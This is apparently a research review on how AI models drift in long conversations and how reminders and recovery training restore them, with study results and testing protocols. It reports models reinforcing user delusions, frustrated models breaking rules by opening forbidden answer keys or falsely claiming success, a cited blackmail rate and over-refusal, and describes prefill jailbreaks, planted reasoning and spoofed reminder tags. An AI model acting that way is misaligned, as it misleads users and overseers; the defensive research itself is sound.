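Two GPT models rated how strongly the assistant had endorsed the user's beliefs in each conversation, on a scale from −1 to 4. The transcripts they rated did not include the intervention prompts. Grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73).

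Nine pairs of conversations is a small sample, but the results were consistent. The significance test compares the result with all 512 ways of swapping the labels within the pairs. Its p-value was 0.0078, or 4 out of 512, which is possible only if grounding gave the lower score for eight of the nine users.

The comparison between the two interventions is more relevant to reminders, and it showed no clear difference. Grounding scored 0.03 points lower than the one-time persona, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18. Repeating the message may therefore add nothing to a good initial instruction, at least within 12 turns. But the study had so few users that it could have missed a modest advantage for either intervention, and a one-time instruction might fade over several hundred turns.

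Grounding looked more effective in the earlier poster. With GPT-4o as the assistant, the average endorsement score was 1.95 without an intervention, 1.38 with the persona and 1.04 with grounding. Grounding's advantage over no intervention also grew as the conversation continued. But the main analysis treated about 400 replies as independent observations, although many came from the same conversation, so its very small p-values overstate the certainty of the result. The poster also gives the scale as 1 to 5, but a mean of 1.04 with the reported standard deviation of 1.13 is impossible on that scale. The later pilot is more reliable because it scored whole conversations.

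In the poster, a combination of grounding, therapist-style guidelines and summaries of the user's beliefs scored 1.19, no better than grounding alone. The summaries may have put the delusional beliefs back into the model's context, which would fit the idea that what is in the context affects the model's behaviour. But the difference is small enough to be chance, and Chung and colleagues didn't test the summaries separately.

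Both studies measured prevention or slowing, because neither waited for the model to start endorsing a delusion before intervening. Neither included a placebo interruption. Hiding the prompts from the judges in the pilot didn't fully hide which intervention each conversation had received, since a simple classifier could identify it from the assistant's text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Some of the lower scores could therefore reflect a more cautious style. Liu and colleagues warn that results from simulated users and automated judges can't establish a benefit to real people.

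### What companies do in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates the safeguards. The company said it was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations, and that ChatGPT reminds users to take a break during very long sessions.

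OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The figure reflects changes to the model itself, so it isn't evidence about whether reminders work.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further updates that help ChatGPT notice risk from subtle cues that emerge over time. Removing a spiral from the model's context can remove those cues too. A model frustrated with a puzzle loses little when its outbursts are deleted, but a user's earlier messages may be the only sign that they are in danger. Without those messages, the model may treat an alarming question as an innocent one. The user also remembers the conversation, so clearing the context resets only the model.

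Anthropic has put reminders into conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In Anthropic's *System prompts*, the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 state that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", so Anthropic may add a set of reminders, inside a labelled tag, to the end of the user's message. The instructions tell Claude to follow the reminders if they are relevant and otherwise carry on as normal.

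This arrangement places the reminder next to the reply, where text worked best in several experiments, and uses the system prompt to give it authority in advance. But a user could type the same tag. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish page with the English prompt, states that genuine reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions. Claude should be wary of any tagged text in a user's message that encourages it to act against its values.

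The same prompt contains standing instructions for both kinds of spiral. If a user shows signs of losing touch with reality, Claude should share its concerns and avoid reinforcing the user's mistaken beliefs. When a user criticises its work, Claude should admit mistakes but avoid "collapsing into self-abasement", and it shouldn't become more submissive if the user turns abusive. Anthropic added the passage about self-abasement in the January 2026 version.

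Like the reassurance that Soligo and colleagues tested, these instructions in Anthropic's chatbot prompts are present from the start and meant to prevent a spiral. They can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed calm in those tests, because the researchers used it through a developer interface, where the chatbot prompts don't apply.

Some users have complained about the long-conversation reminders. UX Magazine's *The long conversation problem* describes productive collaborations that turn sour after the reminders appear and Claude becomes critical. One user reported that every sufficiently long conversation had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. The article is an opinion piece based on anecdotes and makes no comparison with equally long conversations without reminders, so it can't show how often this happens or whether the reminders caused it.

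The complaint is plausible, though, because a warning to look out for delusions, repeated in every message, could lead a model to treat an enthusiastic but healthy user as unwell, much as safety reminders made some models refuse harmless requests. The 2026 prompt says that reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as detachment from reality. The earlier Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts lack this sentence, and Anthropic gives no reason for adding it.

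Outsiders can't easily check how the reminders work now. The published prompts describe the reminders' purpose but don't include their wording or report any test of their effect. The software developer Simon Willison notes that important parts of the system prompt for the more recent Claude Fable 5.1 remain unpublished.

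## Training a model to recover by itself

A reminder only works if somebody, or some piece of software, inserts it, so developers have also tried to train models that correct themselves. Such training can make a model less likely to slip, or it can make the model more likely to notice a slip and return. The share of bad answers depends on both:

share of bad answers = P(slip) × (1 − P(return after a slip))

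Suppose a model slips in 20% of its answers and recovers in 10% of those cases, so 18% of its answers end badly. Training that cuts slips to 2% lowers this share to 1.8%. Training that leaves slips at 20% but raises the recovery rate to 90% lowers it to 2%. These two trained models would score almost the same on an ordinary test. But if an attacker forces the slip by writing the first harmful sentence, the first model's answers end badly 90% of the time and the second's only 10%.

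Soligo and colleagues used preference training to calm Gemma, and it worked mostly by preventing slips, since the trained model was still bad at getting out of a spiral. Fine-tuning against many-shot pressure is closer to recovery training, because it teaches the model to give a good answer after a run of bad ones.

### Examples that begin badly and end in a refusal

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at recovering once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises answers the model has produced itself, so a model that always opens with a refusal gets no feedback on what to do in the middle of a harmful answer.

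Deep alignment supplies the missing examples. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the researchers collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama 2 7B to reduce this loss:

loss = 0.2 × average of −log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of the harmful answer) + 0.8 × average of −log P(normal answer | harmless request)

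Half the time k is 0, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100, so the harmful answer breaks off, often mid-sentence, and a refusal follows. The loss covers only the refusal, so the training doesn't teach the model to write the harmful opening. The second term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before.

When an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer (a prefill), the training cut the attack success rate from 57.0% to 4.5%. It also helped against attacks that change only the request. Adding an optimised string of characters to the prompt worked 65.6% of the time before the training and 19.0% after it. The model's general usefulness hardly changed. However, every prefill in this test was shorter than the longest opening in the training data, and in the later tests with 500-token prefills, the protection weakened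 well beyond that length.

### Discarding the whole answer

Deep alignment leaves the harmful opening in the response. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to retract it by writing a special reset token. The software then deletes the part of the response before the token and shows the user only what follows.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate resets, with a loss much like the one above:

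loss = −log P(reset token, safe answer | request, unsafe opening) − log P(safe answer | request)

The second stage used preference pairs. These ranked an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer above a complete unsafe answer. To discourage needless resets, they also ranked a safe answer with no reset above a safe opening followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

On 1,033 harmful requests, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time after both stages, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 6.1% and 10.8%. Imitation alone had little effect, since Llama used the reset token in 0.2% of its answers to these requests after the first stage and in 49.9% after the second. Imitating calm answers had also failed to calm Gemma, while preference training succeeded.

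The trained Llama reset about half of its answers, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers only 5% of the time, so many of the resets must have discarded harmless text, as the researchers acknowledge. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful word on these requests. On tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

The model can still read the discarded text while it writes the replacement. Once the answer is complete, the user's software receives only the replacement, so the next request normally wouldn't include the discarded text. A reminder leaves the bad answer in the transcript and has to counteract its influence.

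### Deleting only the harmful part

If a model has written several good pages and one offensive sentence, resetting discards the good pages too. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore taught models to replace only the harmful passage. The model writes a backtrack token, repeats the harmful passage word for word, writes a replace token and then gives a safe version before carrying on. They had Gemma 2 27B generate 128,000 training examples in which a normal answer turns harmful and is then corrected.

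In the main comparison, an attacker supplied the opening of an answer, which was helpful at first and then turned offensive. Gemma 2 9B gave a harmful continuation in 52 of 100 cases with ordinary training, 45 with reset training and 9 with backtracking.

The gap between 45% and 9% probably exaggerates backtracking's advantage over a full reset. The researchers designed the test for the kind of failure in their training examples. They also credit the reset method to the deep alignment study, which trained refusals early in an answer and used no reset token, so it isn't clear that they tested Zhang and colleagues' method. On a separate set of harmful requests with prefilled answers, backtracking lowered the attack success rate from 61.0% to 5.7%, but the paper gives no result for resetting on that set.

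In a follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, an overlapping team (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on the 2025 data made ordinary answers worse, which the first paper had missed. A judge model preferred the standard model's answers 71.8% of the time. The team fixed this by inserting harmful passages into good answers that the model itself had written, after which the judge showed almost no preference. They also shortened the command, so that the model now outputs the number of tokens to delete instead of repeating the harmful passage.

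The main addition was a stage of reinforcement learning on the model's own mistakes. A second model, the critic, checked each answer for harmful content and assigned a reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Necessary backtrack, then a safe and useful continuation | +1 |
| Necessary backtrack, then an unsafe or poor continuation | −0.2 |
| Unnecessary backtrack | −0.5 |
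| Unsafe answer without backtracking | −1 |

This scheme teaches both aims without preferring either, since a model earns as much for correcting a harmful passage as for never writing one.

One test estimates how much each aim contributed. On harmful requests from a public collection of chats, the attack success rate was 24% for a standard model and 1% for the fully trained one. When the researchers blocked the trained model's backtracking tokens, the rate rose to 18%. By this measure, 17 of the 23 percentage points of improvement depended on the ability to go back, and the other 6 came from slipping less often. The split is approximate because blocking the tokens forces the model to continue from places where it had learned to stop.

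### Recovering from harmful reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and they can be knocked off course there too. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and made the other four continue from them. The four models' average share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58% to 37%.

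Their training method, RECAP, uses the same trick. Half of the safety prompts come with a few hundred words of bad reasoning already in place, which moves towards complying if the request is harmful and towards refusing if it is harmless. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model has to overturn reasoning that looks like its own to earn it. Because the planted reasoning is wrong in both directions, a model can't succeed by refusing everything.

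After RECAP, a small model based on Llama answered safely 98.7% of the time when the test included planted bad reasoning, compared with 79.2% after the same reinforcement learning without planted reasoning. It also gave helpful answers to 91.9% of XSTest's harmless questions. Plain reinforcement learning reduced that figure from 90.4% to 78.0%.

When the researchers planted good reasoning instead of bad, the result was worse than with no planted reasoning, because the model could earn the reward by continuing the good reasoning. Planting bad reasoning in every safety prompt made the model less safe than planting it in half of them, because the model never practised starting well on its own. Training for recovery therefore seems to work best alongside ordinary training.

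Peng and colleagues also attacked the same answer more than once. After the model recovered, they inserted a sentence telling it to ignore the discussion so far, then planted the bad reasoning again. After three rounds, the RECAP model still answered safely 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the comparison model.

The planted reasoning came from other models, and a model's own mistakes may look different. *Self-ReSET* therefore collects the model's own mistakes during training. A separate guard model reads the reasoning token by token. When it marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software cuts the text at the first unsafe point and stores it. The model later continues from the stored text and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. If the request was harmless, the answer must also not be a refusal. The store drops its oldest entries as it fills, so the model mostly practises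 on recent mistakes.

The researchers compared the methods on jailbreak prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak. The figures are shares of safe answers:

| Model | Before training | Plain reinforcement learning | Planted reasoning (RECAP) | Own mistakes (Self-ReSET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
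| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

On Qwen3-8B, planted reasoning did no better than plain reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that borrowed mistakes help less as models get better at reasoning. But Peng and colleagues found a clear gain on the smaller Qwen3-4B, from 80.7% to 90.7% on the same collection, so differences in training set-up may also have contributed.

Models still often failed to recover from slips that were hard for them to recognise, although practice on their own mistakes, through Self-ReSET, helped more than any other method. In one test, the planted reasoning gradually made a harmful request look less serious. The two DeepSeek models never answered safely before training, and did so 23.5% and 37% of the time after Self-ReSET training, compared with at most 10.5% after other methods.

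All of these methods bring a model back within a single answer and depend on a classifier, critic or ready-made example to identify the slip during training. A persona that fades over twenty turns has no obvious point at which it fails. None of the methods trains a model to return to a role it left several turns earlier.

### Rewarding a consistent persona

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained models to keep a persona throughout a conversation. As with the simulated students with ADHD, the models played people: a student with a preferred way of learning, a patient with a mental health condition, and a partner in casual conversation. Without this training, models playing patients often seemed cured after a few turns. The researchers had already put an explicit reminder of the role into every step and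 regenerated replies in which the model stopped playing it, but inconsistencies remained common.

The reward came from a judge model that compared each line with the persona description:

consistency = (J(P, r₁) + J(P, r₂) + … + J(P, r_T)) ÷ T

Here P is the description, r₁ to r_T are the model's lines, and J is 1 if the judge finds a line consistent with the description and 0 if not. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on this reward with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. At each turn, the model received the whole conversation so far as input and a reward for its next line.

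Training raised consistency by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and consistency stayed high in longer conversations. The abstract reports a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%, but this figure seems to be the 58.5% gain in consistency, which is a different quantity. If the untrained model's scores from elsewhere in the paper apply, the share of inconsistent lines fell from about 38% to 2% in casual conversation and from 34% to 10% for patients, both much larger reductions than 55%.

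These figures come from the same measure that served as the reward, so part of the gain may reflect lines that suit the judge. The test conversations also reused existing personas, so they don't show how well the training carries over to new ones. Abdulhai and colleagues add that their reward may penalise reasonable change. A real patient might feel a little better after a good conversation, but the reward favours a simulated patient who stays depressed.

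This is mainly training against slips, because the researchers measured how often lines matched the persona, not what happened after a slip. It might also teach some recovery, since a line that returns to the persona after a slip during training still earns the full reward. Another of their measures couldn't reward a return in this way because it compares each line with all the earlier ones. After a slip, the next line scores zero whether it returns to the persona, which contradicts the slip, or continues the slip, which contradicts the lines before it.

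### Calm solutions and planted errors

Jhaveri and colleagues combined the two aims with Gemma 3 27B, the model whose replies become distressed when a user keeps rejecting its answers. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated calmly, and on 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed a planted error. The training data contained no hostile users.

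A judge scored the frustration in the model's final reply from 0 to 10, both in conversations full of rejection and in matched conversations without it. In the original model, rejection raised the score by 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the type of conversation. Fine-tuning cut this rise by 1.78 points (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.46).

The calm tone was not essential. Neutral narration with the same error-fixing episodes cut the rise by 1.20 points, and calm narration without them cut it by 1.18, differences that the researchers don't regard as significant. The episodes did affect how often the models repaired a wrong step in partly worked solutions. The model trained on calm narration with the episodes repaired the step 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points more often than the original, while the one trained on calm narration alone repaired it 2.0 to 3.2 points less often.

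Two other interventions reduced frustration about as much but made the model worse at correcting errors, so lower frustration alone does not show that a model has recovered in a useful sense. One trained the model to have a joyful character, using the method from *Open Character Training*. This model caught 24.5% of planted errors, compared with 40.5% for the original. The other trained the model on synthetic documents that presented failed attempts as a normal part of long projects. That model repaired wrong steps 22.7 percentage points less often and objected to 21% of correct solutions, up from 10%.

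The researchers also tried a remedy that needs no training. They filled the prompt with 32 examples of calm replies to complaints about failure, but this produced negative emotion instead of calm. They don't explain why, though the 32 complaints in the examples may have contributed.

### The same history for every model

A calmer model writes calmer replies, which become part of its context and make the next reply calmer. Its better behaviour late in a conversation could therefore come entirely from its calmer earlier replies. To rule this out, Jhaveri and colleagues gave every model identical conversation histories, in which the original Gemma had faced seven rejections. They then gave each model a chance to break a rule, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle.

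They also read the models' activations with probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate how strongly a concept such as frustration is present. On these histories, rejection had raised the original model's frustration reading by 1.21 standard deviations, its judged frustration was 4.63, and it broke rules 64.7% of the time. The table shows how far each trained model differed from it:

| Training | Judged frustration | Frustration probe | Rule-breaking | Change in the extra rule-breaking caused by rejection |
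|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm narration with error-fixing | −1.47 | −0.42 | −18.5 points | −3.8 points |
| Neutral narration with error-fixing | −0.68 | −0.31 | −16.3 points | +2.0 points |
| Calm narration only | −0.77 | −0.32 | −11.7 points | +2.6 points |
| Joyful character | −2.02 | −0.66 | −29.2 points | −12.5 points |
| Documents about failure | −1.19 | −1.07 | −39.1 points | −18.7 points |

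Every trained model broke fewer rules than the original when it continued the same text, so a better transcript can't be the whole explanation.

The last column changes the interpretation, however. The original model broke rules 49.2% of the time after neutral replies, and rejection added 15.5 points. Calm narration with error-fixing lowered the rate after rejection to 46.2%, which is below the original 49.2% and gives a recovery fraction of about 1.2. But the same training also lowered the rate after neutral replies to about 34.5%, so rejection still added nearly 12 points, and the reduction from 15.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. The training made the model better behaved in general without clearly making it more resistant to rejection. Only the joyful character and the documents about failure removed most of the effect of rejection, and those were the two that damaged error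 correction.

### Ending a disturbed state or hiding it

Training a model on calm answers rewards calm language, so the model might learn to sound calm while whatever disturbed its behaviour remains. Jhaveri and colleagues warn that this kind of training could suppress the expression of such states (patterns in the model's activations and behaviour) and make them harder to detect.

In the test with identical histories, the tone and internal readings improved and rule-breaking fell. If the training had only hidden the state, only the tone should have improved. Soligo and colleagues also found weaker signs of negative emotion in Gemma's middle layers after their preference training. These results are good evidence that the training did more than hide the state, at least in this model.

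These results don't show that the state has gone. With calm narration and error-fixing, the frustration reading lost only about a third of the increase caused by rejection, and a similar reading for desperation fell by less than a fifth. A probe can also give a wrong reading after fine-tuning if the training has slightly changed the direction of the pattern it detects.

Even before any training, the model's tone was a poor guide to whether it would break rules. It was more likely to break a rule when its frustration and desperation readings were higher just before it had the chance, but the judge's score for visible frustration did not predict rule-breaking. A developer who monitors only the wording could therefore miss the models most likely to misbehave, and training that improves the wording first would make this problem worse.

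The readings may not reflect a cause of the misbehaviour, though. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activations towards desperation, rule-breaking fell slightly, but it fell about as much when they pushed in a random direction. However, their pushes were small, and they cite another study in which pushing a model towards desperation raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%.

A model can also appear calm again before it has recovered in other ways. After a neutral turn had almost ended Gemma's visible frustration, it still reported negative feelings on a questionnaire. This was the original model, so the finding isn't evidence that training hides anything. Gemma also had the whole conversation in its context when it answered, and may have been describing the mood the transcript implied.

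In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants to train the model to remain stable under pressure and to resist attempts to unsettle its values or its sense of itself. This aim provides no evidence about whether a model that appears stable is actually stable.

Backtracking raises a more literal version of the same problem. The software deletes the harmful draft before the user sees it, so a model that often slips but always recovers looks the same as one that never slips, unless the operator keeps the deleted text.

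## Testing whether a recovery lasts

One good answer after a reminder does not show that a model has recovered for the rest of the conversation, because the model may relapse at the next turn. *TAF-MED* (2026), which did not test reminders, had eight models talk for three turns with users who said they planned to treat themselves for a medical problem. In 61.4% of the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe answer, the model gave an unsafe one later. Grok 4.3 had the lowest share of such failures, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%.

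To test whether a recovery lasts, an experimenter has to keep following the conversation after the recovery and compare it with other versions of the same conversation. Separate studies have used most parts of such a test, but none has combined them.

### Setting up the comparison

The first step is to measure the behaviour just before the reminder, to confirm that the model has lost it. Otherwise, a reminder that prevented the loss could be mistaken for one that reversed it. But if the experimenter keeps only conversations with a bad answer, some of those answers will have been bad by chance, and the next one would probably have been better even without the reminder.

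The experimenter then makes three copies of the conversation. One receives the reminder, one receives a placebo reminder and one continues with nothing added. The third copy shows how much the model recovers unaided, and the placebo shows how much any interruption helps. Because the copies share the same history, a difference between them can't come from one group having had harder conversations.

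The pooled scores from the coding sessions of Ding and colleagues show how to divide the credit. The model scored 1.54 with no insertion, 2.00 with the unit-conversion placebo and 2.91 with the identity reminder:

total gain = 2.91 − 1.54 = 1.37

gain with the placebo = 2.00 − 1.54 = 0.46

share of the gain due to any structured interruption = 0.46 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 34%

About a third of the gain did not depend on what the reminder said about the assistant. This share varies with the placebo used, and is 26% and 45% with the other two. The reminder also scored close to the scale's maximum of 3, so the comparison may understate how much its content contributed.

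The experimenter also needs an undisturbed conversation of the same length for comparison. Without one, they could mistake an overshoot for a return to normal, or an effect of length for destabilization. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) made this comparison with seven small open models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. A user insisted on a wrong answer with growing force and then withdrew the claim. Neutral conversations of similar length changed the probability of the wrong answer by only 0.007 on average, so length did not explain the effect of the pressure.

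### Following each copy

The experimenter then measures all the copies at several points after the insertion, for example after 1, 5, 20 and 100 turns. This helps avoid mistaking a temporary improvement for a lasting recovery. As in the coding study, the experimenter should ask each test question in a throwaway copy, so that the questions don't act as reminders themselves.

How many turns a test should cover depends on the kind of conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* followed sampled conversations to the 101st turn. Replies kept becoming less safe after the eleventh turn, so a test that stopped after ten turns would have missed the later decline.

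In some copies, the experimenter should reapply the original pressure, because a model may behave well only while that pressure is absent. If an attacker's examples caused the failure, the experimenter adds more of them, and if repeated rejection caused it, the user starts rejecting answers again.

Some test questions should cover behaviour that the reminder does not mention, because a model that recovers only the behaviour it was reminded of may be following a new instruction without having returned to its role. For instance, after reminding the assistant that it has no aesthetic preferences, the experimenter could test whether it admits a mistake or warns about a risky command.

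At least one measure should not rely on a judge model, since judges can disagree and may reward the right tone. Shnaidman used the probabilities that the model itself gave to the answer labels A, B, C and so on. The main measure was the hysteresis gap:

hysteresis gap = P(wrong answer after the repair) − P(same wrong answer in a clean conversation)

To count as restored, a model also had to return close to its clean levels of accuracy, certainty and probability for the correct answer. If the test had measured only the gap, a model could have passed by becoming unsure about everything. For an assigned role, a program could check output formats or record whether an agent opens a forbidden file. These checks matter because a model's tone can recover before its self-reports do, as in the frustration experiments of Jhaveri and colleagues.

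Finally, the experimenter checks harmless requests and ordinary tasks, to avoid counting a uselessly cautious model as recovered. This check should continue past the first refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models in 5,970 conversations where a harmless user explained a request that had sounded harmful. It reported that a model's first answer did not predict how useful the model would become after the explanation, or how much safety it would give up. Some models only repeated earlier material. Users who clarified what they wanted got more useful answers, while those who simply pushed back got less useful ones that were no safer.

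### Durability and relapse time

The experimenter measures durability by plotting the recovery fraction against distance. They recalculate the fraction at each distance from the scores of the reminder, no-reminder and undisturbed conversations at that point.

A curve that stays near 1 indicates a full and lasting recovery, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 means the recovery was temporary. The placebo should have its own curve on the same graph. The experimenter should also report the raw scores, because if the copy without a reminder recovers too, the loss used as the divisor will be close to zero.

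An average can also hide what happens in individual conversations. A fraction of 0.5 after 20 turns could mean that every conversation is half recovered, or that half of them have relapsed completely. Relapse time, the first distance at which a conversation's score falls below a threshold the experimenter set in advance, separates these cases. If the undisturbed score is 90 and the destabilized score is 50, the threshold might be 70.

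Some conversations will end before any relapse, so their relapse time is unknown. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, deals with this problem. It calls such cases censored and counts each one only for as long as somebody observed it. The survival curve S(t) gives the estimated share of conversations that have not relapsed by turn t. The standard estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, multiplies the survival rates at each turn where a relapse occurs:

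S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of conversations still under observation just before that turn, and d is the number that relapse then. Suppose the model recovers in 20 conversations and relapses in 4 of them at turn 5. The curve falls to 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Six users then end their conversations, which leaves ten. If 2 of the ten relapse at turn 10, the curve falls to 0.80 × (1 − 2/10) = 0.64. Counting the 14 conversations with no observed relapse would give 70%, but that treats the six that ended early as if they had not relapsed by turn 10. The 0.64 estimate is valid only if those six were as likely to relapse as the rest, which would not be true if users had left because the answers were getting worse.

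The undisturbed conversations need a survival curve too. If a healthy model falls below the threshold in 2% of its answers by chance, only 67% (0.98²⁰) of undisturbed conversations will get through 20 turns without an apparent relapse. Counting a relapse only after two low scores in a row would reduce the number of these false relapses.

Counting the turns until relapse in every copy is fairer than counting them only where the insertion worked. If the model never recovered, the relapse is recorded at turn zero. A reminder may rescue difficult cases that a placebo can't, and those may relapse sooner, so counting only the recoveries could make the reminder look less durable.

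### Survival analysis of conversations

Recent studies have used survival analysis to time a model's first failure, but not its relapse after a reminder. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which tests a way of training models that read both text and images, is the closest in form to a relapse study. The researchers scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, counted the first score below 2 as a failure and stopped after ten turns. The original models often failed in more than half of their conversations. The trained models lasted longer, even when the researchers moved the threshold. A relapse study should also test different thresholds, because any single one is partly arbitrary.

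*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. In 84,540 runs, agents could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. They took the small reward in about one in six runs. Because fewer than half of the runs ended this way, there is no median survival time, so the researchers also report the average number of steps survived within the test (the area under the survival curve), which was 16.5.

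The models also failed at different times, with GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B tending to give in early. Across all the models, agents that failed early most often wrote about temptation, while those that failed later more often wrote about costs and benefits or fatigue. These explanations may not reveal the real causes, but two models with the same failure rate can still fail at different times. If a model relapsed immediately after a reminder, that would suggest the reminder never worked, while a late relapse would suggest that its effect faded.

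Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied nine models under up to eight hostile follow-ups, including emotional appeals, rudeness and false claims of expert agreement. They kept only conversations that began with a correct answer and recorded the turn at which the model first gave a wrong one. They also modelled the hazard, which is the probability that a model answers wrongly at a given turn after answering correctly at every earlier one. An abrupt change between one user message and the next raised the hazard sharply. But the follow-ups used different tactics, so the size of the change may partly reflect which tactic came next.

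The finding that gradual change protects a model is less secure. A longer conversation accumulates more change, regardless of why it lasted. Another part of the paper even treats the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as the high-risk group.

The researchers turned one of their models into an early warning. It estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2) ÷ S(t)

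If S is 0.80 now and will be 0.60 in two turns, the risk is 25%. In 140 held-out conversations, the monitor warned of 76% of the failures, typically two turns ahead. It also gave false alarms in 19% of the conversations that never failed. The adaptive reminders in the experiment by Leins and colleagues came only after the score dropped, whereas a monitor like this could send a reminder beforehand. Li, Krishnan and Padman ran the monitor only on finished conversations, so they couldn't test whether acting on its warnings helps.

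### How many clean results are enough?

A short run without a relapse is weak evidence. If the true relapse rate is p, the probability of seeing no relapse in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with n clean trials, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reminder works in all five trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45. A reminder that fails 45% of the time would still succeed five times in a row in about one of every 20 sets of five trials. The perfect scores that Ding and colleagues got from five answers at each distance are therefore compatible with frequent failures.

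An experimenter needs 59 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, because 59 is the smallest n for which (0.95)ⁿ is at most 0.05. If one trial fails, the experimenter needs 93 trials in total. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

The trials have to be independent, and 59 answers from one conversation are not, because they share a history and may all succeed or fail for the same reason. The five answers in the coding test have the same weakness, since they all came from one session. A claim about behaviour after 100 turns needs 59 separate conversations, each continued that far.

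### What existing designs leave out

The experiments on reminders and other prompt changes cover different parts of this protocol:

| Study | What destabilized the model | When the repair came | Placebo | Longest distance | Pressure renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leins and colleagues | Ordinary conversation | On a schedule, or after a drop in score | No | 8 turns on the fixed schedule | Conversation continued |
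| Dongre and colleagues, customers | Ordinary conversation | Turns 4 and 7 | No | A few turns | Conversation continued |
| Dongre and colleagues, rewriting | Conflicting style requests | Turns 3 and 6 of 8 | No | 2 turns | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues | Long coding session | After drift | Yes | About 100 messages | Session continued |
| Fraile Navarro | Missing persona description | After the failure | No | Next reply | No |
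| Chen and colleagues | Up to 256 bad examples | After the final question | No | Next reply | No |
| Soligo and colleagues | Repeated rejection | From the first message | No | 3 turns | Yes |
| Ben-Zion and colleagues | Distressing story | After the story | Yes | Next answer | No |
| Shnaidman | User insisting on a wrong answer | After the pressure | No | Next answer | No |

None of these designs combines a confirmed loss, a placebo, a long distance and renewed hostile pressure. The coding study comes closest, but ordinary coding work doesn't counteract the reminder as an attacker or an angry user would. Peng and colleagues renewed an attack by planting bad reasoning again after the model had recovered, but they tested a trained model without a reminder, and only within one answer.

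### Neutral or hostile follow-ups

Neutral follow-ups, such as a request to run the tests, take little effort and are easy to standardise. Using the same messages in every copy also makes the results easy to compare. These follow-ups isolate whether the reminder's effect fades as more text accumulates. If a reminder fails under these conditions, there is no need for a harder test.

Any repair can look effective, or even unnecessary, if the messages that follow it are neutral. In the frustration experiments, a single neutral turn calmed the model's tone without a reminder. A reassuring message and a placebo would probably have scored equally well on the next answer, but they might have differed once the rejections resumed.

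Hostile follow-ups are closer to the conditions that make people want reminders, but they are harder to test fairly. A simulated attacker adapts to each reply, so the copies soon receive different messages. A fixed script avoids this, though its messages may stop making sense as the conversations diverge. The order of the messages should also vary across trials, because Li, Krishnan and Padman found that abrupt changes raised the risk of failure.

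A reasonable plan is to follow the reminder with neutral turns and renew the pressure after, say, 0, 10 and 50 of them, using a separate copy of the conversation each time. If the model resists the pressure immediately after the reminder but not 50 turns later, its resistance has faded, even if its ordinary answers still look normal.

### A reminder or a fresh start

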